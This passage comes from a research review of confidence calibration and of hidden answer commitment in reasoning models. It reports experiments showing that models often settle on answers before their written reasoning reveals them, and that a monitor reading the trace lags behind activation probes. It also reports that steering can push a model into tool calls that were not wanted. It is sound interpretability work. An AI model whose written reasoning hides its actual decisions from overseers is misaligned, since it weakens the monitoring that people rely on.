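| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

For the 7B model on mathematics, the swapped version had a slightly better ECE and Brier score, while CALIBER had a better AUROC (0.806 versus 0.790). In the other seven comparisons, the matched targets gave a lower ECE.

In theory, the swap should mainly harm the second number, because before the trace the solve rate is the best report under either target. After the answer, the best report differs between the two targets whenever some runs on a question succeed and others fail. The difference is small if nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail, which may be why the swap did no clear harm to the 7B model on mathematics. The researchers swapped both targets together, so the test cannot separate the two effects. The training schedules may also have differed for the 30B model, since the paper describes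 a 400-step first stage for the swapped version and a 100-step one for CALIBER.

### Estimates partway through

A model could also estimate its chances at any point between these two numbers. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on activations from early in the reasoning trace. The study covered two 8-billion-parameter models and 1,500 problems from MATH, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84.

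Four tokens are too few to contain much of a solution, so the probe probably relied mostly on the question, including its difficulty. The reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only each problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 overall, but 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. A probe trained on the question alone would show whether the first four tokens added anything, but David does not report one.

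The probe may also have predicted response length. David stopped every response at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. If many of them were cut off before an answer, part of the probe's success could come from recognising problems that need long solutions. The cap also affects comparisons along the trace, because easy problems finish early and only harder ones remain at longer lengths. Between 4 and 32 tokens, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on easy problems and from 0.72 to 0.76 on hard ones. This is some evidence that the early part of the trace added information.

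Zhou and colleagues' comparison of runs on the same question suggested that information about the particular run seems to arrive mainly later in the reasoning. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that token-level confidence carries most of its information about correctness near the end. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), agreement among five sampled answers at the first step predicted final correctness with an AUROC of only 0.547.

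Barkan and colleagues gave ten models software-repair tasks with up to 70 tool calls. After each call, the model estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed. After submitting its work, it reflected on the result and gave a final confidence estimate. The tool results gave the models new outside evidence, which could have improved their estimates.

The final AUROC was significantly higher than the first for only four of the ten models. The Claude Sonnet models improved during the early steps, then fell below their starting level. They quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which raised their AUROC at first, but their confidence then climbed slowly on tasks they would fail. Several of them improved markedly when they reflected on their submitted work. The reasoning models did no better than the others, even though they reasoned between calls.

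Confidence may rise because a model settles on an approach early and then writes text that supports it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this argument. It assumes that the model chooses a hypothesis at the start, that correctness depends only on this choice, and that confidence increases with the share of later text that agrees with it. Under these assumptions, confidence rises with length while accuracy stays the same. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which do not hold for a trace in which the model changes its answer.

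*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that answers mathematics questions about images. The probability that the model assigned to its final answer grew at about the same rate along the trace whether that answer was right or wrong. Some growth was inevitable, because the researchers tracked the answer that the model ended up giving. But since the rate was similar in both cases, growth alone was not a sign that the answer was right.

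These experiments suggest that prediction and judgement lie on a continuum of available evidence. The question can provide some evidence of whether a model will succeed, a partial trace more, and a complete trace more still, although the model does not always use the extra evidence well. Prediction and judgement could still differ in what the estimate refers to. David's probes and Barkan and colleagues' repeated requests concern the eventual outcome, so they produce predictions. When researchers cut a trace short and require an answer before a confidence estimate, the result is a judgement of the answer the model would give at that point.

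Suppose a model is a third of the way through a trace and would answer 155 if it had to stop there. That answer has a 20% chance of being right, but 60% of runs that begin the same way end with the right answer. The model should report 20% for its current answer and 60% for its eventual success. Later it switches to 145 and keeps that answer to the end. This point is called *commitment*, and from then on the two probabilities are equal.

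If there is a boundary between predicting and judging within a run, the point where the model commits to an answer is a natural place to look for it. Researchers would have to ask for both estimates at the same points in a trace and see when they converge. The improvement in the Sonnet models after submission could come from having a finished answer or from extra reflection, because Barkan and colleagues also changed the request at that point by asking the models to reflect.

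## Whether confidence stated after reasoning is a check of the answer

Users of reasoning models usually see a confidence that the model states after it has committed to an answer. This suggests an argument that the number is not a prediction at all:

1. When the model states its confidence, its trace already contains a candidate answer.
2. The confidence depends on that candidate and on the reasoning that led to it.
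3. Confidence that depends on a candidate in this way is a judgement of the candidate.
4. The stated confidence is therefore after-the-fact verification.

Step 4 goes further than step 3. A model can judge an answer without examining it, for example by reporting how settled the answer is. *Verification* is a check that could reveal an error.

The first premise is true of most questions with short answers. It fails when a trace hits a token limit before reaching an answer, when a trace ends with two candidate answers still open, and when a model working on a long software task states its confidence before it has anything to submit. In these cases the model has no settled answer to check, so its confidence is still a prediction.

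### Confidence formed just after the answer

The second premise is about what happens inside the model. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions that the model answered without reasoning. The model first gave a short answer. A second prompt then showed it the question, its answer, a line break and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the model's next token began its rating.

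The researchers compared two explanations. The model might work out its confidence on request, when it reaches the final colon, or it might form an assessment as soon as the answer is complete, store it in its activations and retrieve it later. The line break after the answer distinguishes these explanations because the model has not yet read the request for a rating at that point. However, the prompt opens by announcing a question and the model's earlier answer, which may hint that a review is coming.

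The first experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it processes a prompt. Kumaran and colleagues computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers with very low confidence from the average for 25 with very high confidence. All fifty answers were correct, so the direction reflects how confident the model was rather than whether it was right. Adding the direction at the line break raised the confidence rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but mainly at layers 30 to 35. One would expect these later layers to matter at the colon if the model stores an assessment at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

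Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, which destroyed the information about what the answer was, and confidence fell to the lowest rating. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24% of the lost confidence, and restoring the token after it recovered none. Replacing only the line break's activations with an average, while leaving the answer intact, partly disrupted the ratings.

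To test whether the line break holds only a copy of the answer, from which the model later works out its confidence, the researchers swapped activations at the line break between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the model's confidence in high-confidence answers, and the reverse swap raised confidence. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect. The recipient's question and answer stayed the same, so the activations must carry information about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

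The last experiment blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token draws information from earlier ones. With a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect at earlier layers. The results were less clear for the longer prompt with ten ratings.

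| What the researchers blocked in the longer prompt | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| All later tokens reading the line break | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the last token of the answer | 50% |
| The same, except that the line break could still read it | 20% |
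| All later tokens reading any of the answer | 70% |
| The same, except that the line break could still read it | 40% |

The line break therefore carries much of the information, but other tokens that attend to the answer matter too. In this prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the line break from the final colon, and some of the assessment may happen there, after the request. Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the main mechanism but not the only one. Whether the assessment happens before or after the request, the rating depends heavily on the answer, as the second premise requires.

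### What the stored confidence contains

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model's stated confidence simply reflects the probabilities it had given to the tokens of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together predicted 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break predicted a further 38%.

They repeated the interventions at the colon immediately before the answer, where the activations determine the answer's first token. Steering, patching and averaging there had no effect on the rating. The patching result is not very informative, because a token before the answer could not restore information about it. The steering and averaging results are more informative, because if the model predicted its success from the question and repeated that prediction after answering, changing its activations at the colon should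 have changed the rating. An early prediction could also be stored at other tokens in the question, so the experiment does not entirely rule this out. But it is good evidence that confidence stated after an answer is more than a prediction made earlier.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored confidence as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but their accuracy figures are a reason for caution. The average token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. Although stated confidence contains a lot that token probabilities don't, the additional content did not make it a better guide to correctness.

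### The same experiments in a reasoning model

Gemma gave its answers without a trace, so these results may not carry over to reasoning models. Kumaran and colleagues repeated part of the work with Magistral Small, Mistral AI's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. It reasoned about trivia questions for up to 1,024 tokens. In a second prompt, they gave it the question, trace and answer and had it rate its confidence without further reasoning. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence cases to study.

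Patching again worked at the line break after the answer but not at the next token. Swaps also worked, mostly by raising low confidence. Replacing the line break's activations with an average had no effect, although doing the same to the final colon did. Probes predicted the rating better from later tokens in the trace, and about as well from its last token as from the line break. This suggests that the model could still get the information from the trace when the line break was disabled.

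This supports the second premise for reasoning models, since the confidence is spread over the text that led to the answer. When the model forms that confidence is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues did not report attention blocking for Magistral, so it might still assemble its rating from the trace when asked. A simple explanation for the peak at the end of the trace is that the last token comes just after a candidate answer, as the line break did in the Gemma experiments. This is the case in the example they print, about the name for a hare's nest, where the trace ends by stating the answer, "form".

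If confidence builds up along the trace, the term "after-the-fact" in step 4 is misleading. The model may write its number last, but it could already have done much of the assessment behind that number by then.

### From dependence to judgement

A model can base its confidence on its reasoning trace without checking the answer the trace reaches. A long, muddled trace is a sign of a hard question, and a model could lower its confidence for that reason alone. Training can also produce confidence that isn't specific to the answer given. COREA, for example, rewards a model for stating its solve rate on the question after it has answered.

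A better test is to keep the question the same and change the answer, as *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* does with 1,929 trivia questions. For each question, Gemma 3 27B was given its own answer, a plausible wrong answer, an obviously wrong one and one from an unrelated subject. The prompt labelled each one "the candidate's answer", and the model replied Y or N to whether it was correct. The paper measures the model's sensitivity to errors with d′, which is 0 when the replies are unrelated to correctness and rises as they distinguish right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The model's d′ was 2.57 for the plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for the unrelated ones. Since only the answer changed, the replies must depend on it.

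Models can therefore judge a particular answer, and Kumaran and colleagues prompt them to do so, but a given confidence score may not reflect such a judgment. The yes-or-no ratings in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments came after the answer, yet were almost useless for choosing between a right and a wrong response to the same question. The third step is reasonable when a model has one clear candidate answer and is prompted to judge it, but it needs testing for each method.

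### Confidence as commitment

A judgement might still reflect only how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026) tested for this with two tasks in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again, along with its trace if it was a reasoning model, and chose whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The first task did not mention this choice.

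Kumaran then compared how well the confidence predicted the choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

gap = AUROC for the choice − AUROC for correctness

The study covered four reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, on four benchmarks. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median of 0.16. It was 0.13 in four models without reasoning. The gap was close to zero for confidence based on token probabilities.

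A positive gap can arise even when confidence reflects only evidence about correctness, as it does in the perfectly calibrated model B from the first table. If model B shows the 60 answers it gives 90% confidence and withholds the 40 it gives 15%, its confidence predicts the choice with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, a gap of 0.125. The gap arises because the model bases its choice on its confidence, but some of its high-confidence answers are wrong.

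Kumaran tries to remove this problem. For the models without reasoning, token probabilities were the best available guide to correctness, so he subtracted the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. If the remainder were random noise, it should have predicted neither. This is fairly strong evidence that these models' confidence contains something that affects their willingness to commit to an answer but does not predict whether the answer is correct.

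The evidence is weaker for reasoning models. Token probabilities at the answer are a poor measure of a reasoning model's evidence, because by then the trace has usually made the answer predictable. Kumaran had these probabilities for seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those stated confidence predicted correctness better. Subtracting the probabilities therefore leaves plenty of evidence about correctness. The gap is as large in reasoning models as in the others, but model B shows that a gap this large can arise without a check of the answer.

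Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, using multiple-choice questions and with the model's reasoning switched off. The probes used activations from just after the answer, before any mention of the upcoming choice.

| Target of the probe | AUROC before the answer | AUROC just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will later stand by it | 0.68 | 0.94 |

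The before and after figures are each probe's best result across the model's layers, or close to it. Some difference between the rows is expected, because the model's choice depends on its own state, while correctness depends on facts it may not have. Most of the information about whether the model would stand by its answer appeared only once there was an answer, so the model was not just carrying forward an impression of the question.

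To test for a causal effect, Kumaran took the direction in the model's activations associated with stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model along the remaining direction while it made its choice changed how often it withheld its answer. Steering towards low confidence had a clear effect, but steering towards high confidence had less, perhaps because the model already rarely withheld answers.

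Confidence is still related to correctness. Every reasoning model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every benchmark, by 5 to 26 percentage points. A model's readiness to commit to an answer depends partly on the evidence. But step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a model can judge its answer mainly by its readiness to commit to it.

### Evidence that models detect errors

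To check its answers, a model must sometimes reject them, and must reject wrong answers more often than right ones. In the main experiment of *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and got 75.5% of them right. When asked in a new prompt whether each answer was correct, it accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones.

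This is a real check, but a lenient one. Its value depends on which way it comes out:

P(right | accepted) = 0.755 × 0.98 / (0.755 × 0.98 + 0.245 × 0.68) ≈ 82%

P(right | rejected) = 0.755 × 0.02 / (0.755 × 0.02 + 0.245 × 0.32) ≈ 16%

A rejection is strong evidence of an error, while an acceptance raises the chance that the answer is right by only about six points.

The confidence that the model had stated earlier predicted which of its wrong answers it would accept (AUROC 0.74), while token probabilities did not (0.48). The researchers argue that a system relying on the signal that chose the answer could not detect its own errors, because the chosen answer always has the highest score. That is too strong as a general claim, since the highest-scoring answer may have a probability of only 30%, which already suggests that it could be wrong. In this experiment, token probabilities predicted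 whether an answer was right about as well as stated confidence did (0.76 and 0.74), even though they did not predict which errors the model noticed.

When the researchers destroyed the information about the answer, the model could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the activations at the line break after the answer recovered about 74% of that ability. Disabling only the line break made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

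The model could then answer again. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had accepted, and roughly a third of the changed answers were right. Overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. On these figures, about half of the wrong answers changed and about one in six became right. The check may not explain the whole gain, because the first answers were only a few tokens long, while the second ones often included reasoning, which could have helped by itself.

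All of this happened without a reasoning trace. The researchers suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the same signal, and that it makes them abandon a line of thought and go back. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the model checks its answer during the trace, when it keeps or drops a candidate, and the confidence it states at the end reports how that check went.

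### Information the model holds but does not report

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of Podolak and Verma's proposal that a model has no reliable inner sense of its uncertainty until it writes out alternatives. Gemma wrote no alternatives, but its activations still contained a confidence signal right after the answer. Its confidence ratings depended on that signal and helped predict whether the answer was correct.

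The activations also contain information that the ratings don't. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* compared a probe at the line break with all the model's outputs, including its stated confidence and token probabilities. For wrong answers, the best combination of these outputs had an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting whether the model would accept the answer. The probe did much better, although the paper gives its score as 0.96 in one analysis and 0.89 in another. The probe also did better than chance at predicting which changed answers would be right (0.61), whereas the model's outputs did not (0.48).

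However, most of this unreported information is about what the model will do next, as it is in Kumaran's results for Gemma 4. There, the probe for the later choice outperformed all the model's confidence signals combined by about 0.12. The probe for correctness only matched them, so on those questions the model did not seem to have any knowledge of its mistakes beyond what those signals captured. Kale's probes recognised correct answers better than the open models' stated confidence did, so they are better evidence of unreported information about correctness.

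A reasoning trace may improve stated confidence by adding new evidence, by putting evidence already in the model's activations into words it can use when writing its rating, or both. To tell these apart, one could train a probe on the activations from before the trace and check whether the probe separates right from wrong answers as well as the later rating does.

### When reflection only confirms

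Reasoning models often recheck a candidate answer and agree with it. How much that agreement should raise confidence depends on how likely the model was to agree if the answer had been wrong. With the acceptance rates above, one agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 75.5% to about 82%. Three independent checks that all agreed would raise it to about 90%.

Repeated checks by one model in one trace are unlikely to be independent. The model can see its earlier checks when it makes each new one, and a gap in its knowledge affects them all. In the extreme case, the second and third checks always repeat the first result, so the chance of being right stays at 82%, but a model that treats each agreement as new evidence will still report 90%.

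*The Cost of Reasoning* found a related effect in models that answer questions about images. The more often the final answer appeared in a trace, the higher the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers then hid every mention of the answer in the trace and recalculated the probability, which changed the confidence but not the answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

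| What came before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.14 |
| Trace with the answer hidden | 0.48 |
| Trace with the same number of random tokens hidden | 0.21 |

Most of the damage therefore came from the trace's mentions of its answer. When a trace has already named an answer several times, a high probability for that answer mainly shows that the model can continue its own text. The paper describes an extreme form of this effect in models that repeatedly reason and answer within one conversation.

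Confidence that the models reported when asked showed no such inflation and was almost unrelated to how often the trace mentioned the answer. However, the prompt for it contained the question, the image and the answer but not the trace, so the models had no access to the repetitions. The result may not apply to a reasoning model that writes its confidence at the end of its own trace, because the repetitions are then part of its input. It does suggest, as a simple precaution, asking for the judgement in a fresh prompt that shows only the question and the answer. The drawback is that this also removes any real evidence in the trace, such as an expression of doubt about a step.

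One could test whether reflection works as a check by finding the first complete answer in each reasoning trace and recording whether the model later changes it. A low rate of change would not by itself show that reflection is useless, since a model that is usually right at first has little to correct. It is more informative to compare how often the model keeps right first answers with how often it keeps wrong ones. If the rates are equal, the reflection adds no evidence about correctness, and the model had in effect committed to its answer before the reflection began.

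## Answers present in a model before it writes them

A model may arrive at an answer well before it first writes that answer in its reasoning trace. Researchers can already extract this implicit answer from the model's activations. They look for implicit answers in three ways.

The most direct way to test whether a model has an answer before writing it is to train a probe on the model's activations from just before the reasoning trace or partway through it. This probe predicts which answer the model will give, right or wrong, whereas the probes in earlier sections predict whether the answer will be correct. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using it.

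*Forced answering* manipulates the text instead. Researchers cut the reasoning trace short, add an end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete the answer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it had to stop there. However, the model also does some computation while it processes the added words, so it may not have had that answer before the cut.

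Steering, which Kumaran and colleagues used on confidence ratings, can test whether the information affects what the model does. To apply it to answers, researchers push the activations towards one answer and check whether the model switches to it. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning, so they also push in unrelated directions and compare the effects.

### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

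Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put four kinds of yes-or-no question to five ordinary models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the activations at the final colon. They built their probe as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did, but compared questions the model went on to answer "yes" with those it answered "no", instead of questions it got right with those it got wrong.

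They also took 50 questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced its trace with either three dots or a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the average accuracy over the five models and the range for every other measure.

| Question | Probe AUROC | Accuracy without → with a trace | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
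|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 78% → 80% | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 86% → 86% | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 72% → 82% | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Is the statement about the order of some objects right? | 0.69–0.88 | 69% → 78% | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms and social questions, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any of its trace, and the trace made little difference to average accuracy. But a misleading trace reversed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model.

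The probe and the dots sometimes gave conflicting results. The probe was weakest on ordering questions, yet the dots changed none of the answers for two of the models. Those models may have worked out the answer after the dots, or held it in a form that the probe did not detect. For Gemma 2 9B on sport, by contrast, the probe's AUROC was 0.96, but the dots changed 52% of the answers.

Cox and colleagues repeated the probing on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The AUROC was above 0.9 on anachronisms and considerably lower on the other three tasks. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on the trace to work out their answers.

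Reasoning models' decisions about tools were much easier to predict from their activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and a list of tools (programs the model can call), and recorded whether the model called one. A linear probe on the activations just before the trace predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Probing also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B, so the weaker results Cox and colleagues found for that model probably have more to do with the tasks they used than with reasoning models in general.

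The probe's accuracy dropped about 5% of the way through the trace but was close to perfect by the end. In over 80% of cases, its prediction before the trace matched its prediction at the end. In the rest, either the model changed its answer or the early prediction was wrong.

Some of these choices may be obvious from the prompt. One of the benchmarks, When2Call, includes requests that come with no tools, and a probe could do well on those by detecting the empty tool list. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text would show how much of the probe's score depends on such clues.

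### Steering towards a different answer

Cox and colleagues steered their five ordinary models along the probe's direction, towards the opposite answer, at every token the models wrote. For every model and task, this changed more answers than steering equally strongly at right angles to that direction. At high strength, steering at right angles still changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if it reduced the model to guessing between two options.

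When steering produced a wrong answer, the trace sometimes supported it with an invented fact, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues argue that a coherent case for the wrong answer shows that the model could still reason. But another model reviewed a random sample of 200 steered traces that ended in wrong answers, and judged that only 47 reasoned validly from a false premise. It judged that 40 drew a conclusion that did not follow from true premises, and that 108 had both faults. Many of the changed answers may therefore come from damaged reasoning.

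The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly made the word "yes" or "no" more likely. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering had almost no more effect than unrelated pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probe could decode the answer.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with reasoning models. They computed a direction from the activations just before the trace and added it throughout the prompt and the response. In each condition they tried to reverse 100 decisions. The table shows how many changed at the strongest setting.

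| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7% to 79%, but the lowest figure here is 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on which direction is used, not just on the size of the push.

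In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally responded that it could not play music. Under steering, its reasoning described the same problem but concluded that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned, even though a reasoning trace might be expected to give it a chance to notice and correct a bad decision. With reasoning switched off, steering changed only 18% to 29% of its decisions. The trace may have made steering more effective simply because the researchers also steered every token of it, so it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from the decision the model had formed before the trace.

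### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer before the trace began and again after each sentence. This gives a sequence of answers for every question. Suppose the sequence is

155, 155, 145, 155, 145, 145, 145, 145

The answer changes three times, but only the last change persists. Datta and colleagues therefore report results both for the raw sequence and after smoothing, which ignores a new answer until it has lasted several sentences.

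The experiments tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on four kinds of task. The table shows how often the first forced answer stayed the same throughout the trace.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, raw | Qwen3-4B, smoothed | All five models, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of several tools | 98% | 99% | 87–99% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 59% | 67% | 50–68% |
| Writing a search query | 54% | 63% | 54–88% |
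| Mathematics with a short numerical answer | 19% | 24% | 8–31% |

The models had nearly always chosen a tool before the trace began, which agrees with the probe results. Numerical answers usually changed during the trace. For Qwen3-4B, they changed about seven times per trace on average, though fewer than two of those changes lasted.

The paper reports that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. Weighting the four tasks by their number of questions gives 37% for the raw answers and 31% for the smoothed ones, so the 32% seems to count only lasting changes. The figure would have been much higher on a test set with more mathematics and fewer tool choices.

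Datta and colleagues found that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after its last change of answer. But the last change can be identified only in hindsight. A model that has reached its final answer may still be checking it, and the check could have led to another change.

An answer that never changes may also be a guess that the model has no way to improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was only 5%, but the model kept its first answer throughout its reasoning 39% of the time. On the 2026 AIME, accuracy was 73%, and the model kept its first answer only 27% of the time. The AIME figures are rough because they match 8/11 and 3/11, so they probably come from only 11 problems.

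### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions that cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall, with the harder science questions in GPQA. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final choice separately with a probe, a forced answer and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and either named the option the model had settled on or replied that it could not tell.

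One type of probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far and learns which tokens to weight most. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the study's researchers work, reports that the best such probe identified the final choice on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. Probes that saw a single token reached at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

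Cox and colleagues' probe needed only one token, but it always read the same position and could detect a general idea such as "plausible" or "impossible". Boppana and colleagues trained their single-token probes to work anywhere in a trace and to predict an option letter, which stands for a different answer in every question. A probe's failure may therefore show only that the probe was too simple for the task.

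On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. To summarise this, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the monitor gained accuracy along the trace:

|Δprobe − Δmonitor|

A value near zero means that the answer became clearer in the activations at about the same rate as in the text.

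| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS-120B the value on hard questions was still about half that on easy ones. Answers to hard questions therefore do not always appear at the same rate in the activations and the text. Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the set-up, because the probe always had to guess and the monitor could decline.

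A stricter count avoids this problem. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, or 41%, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final choice from start to finish. One of these traces answered a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

For other easy questions, the model did need its reasoning trace. One question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. At first, the model and the probe both favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2. Both switched to another option at step 38, when the model's reasoning reached the difference between the two versions.

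According to Goodfire's summary, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and taking the probe's choice as the answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA it saved 33% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. So even on hard questions, the probe could often read the answer well before the end of the trace, although rarely at the beginning.

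How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-Redux with four smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The probe tended to predict the final choice from the start of the trace more accurately in larger models, though its accuracy was similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

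*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* makes a broader comparison across nine models and seven benchmarks. On average, the model's internal commitment to an answer matched when that answer appeared in the text at only 61.9% of steps.

### What a model can work out without writing

Recalling a fact takes a single step, but models can also combine facts without writing anything. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to complete. The model reached "Austin" through an internal representation of Texas, and when the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

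Zahedi and colleagues looked for the same route in the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. They used two *lenses*, which convert activations from inside the network into words. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the network's final step, which produces probabilities for the next word. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does the same after adjusting for the average effect of the layers in between. Unlike a probe, neither lens needs training on the questions or their answers.

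The model completed 25 of 46 such sentences about American cities correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the state instead of the capital, such as Florida for Tampa. In the sentences it got right, the J-lens could typically read the state at the city's name from layer 7 of 34. When the researchers swapped in another state at that token, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 attempts. The state was also readable at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it there worked at most 8% of the time. Readable information can therefore have different effects, or none, at different points in the text.

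In 77% of cases with cities outside the United States, however, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country did. The model may have memorised a direct link from the city to the capital, in which case the question took only one step.

In the examples, information about the U.S. state typically reached the last word at about layer 23, and the capital became readable at about layer 27. These two steps took up most of the network's 34 layers. When a model writes down an intermediate result, it can start again from the first layer with that result in its input. This is probably one reason long calculations need a trace.

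A model's accuracy without a reasoning trace roughly measures this limit. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B before it could reason, its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60 on mathematics. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by about 24 and 60 points, respectively. In tests by Cox and colleagues, a trace improved models' accuracy little or not at all on social questions, but it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ordering questions from 65% to 90%.

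Forced answers may understate what a reasoning model can do unaided, because the model would not normally stop so abruptly. Boppana and colleagues found that, in the smaller models trained on R1's output, forced answers fell further behind the probe as the trace went on. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the cause.

### From single facts to ordering puzzles

Zahedi and colleagues also used their lenses to compare four types of task in Gemma 3 4B. They told the model to think step by step, gave it 100 questions of each type and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They checked whether the final answer was the lens's top word at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. Because this gives a word many chances to appear, they made the same check for plausible wrong answers.

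| Task | Correct | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, J-lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
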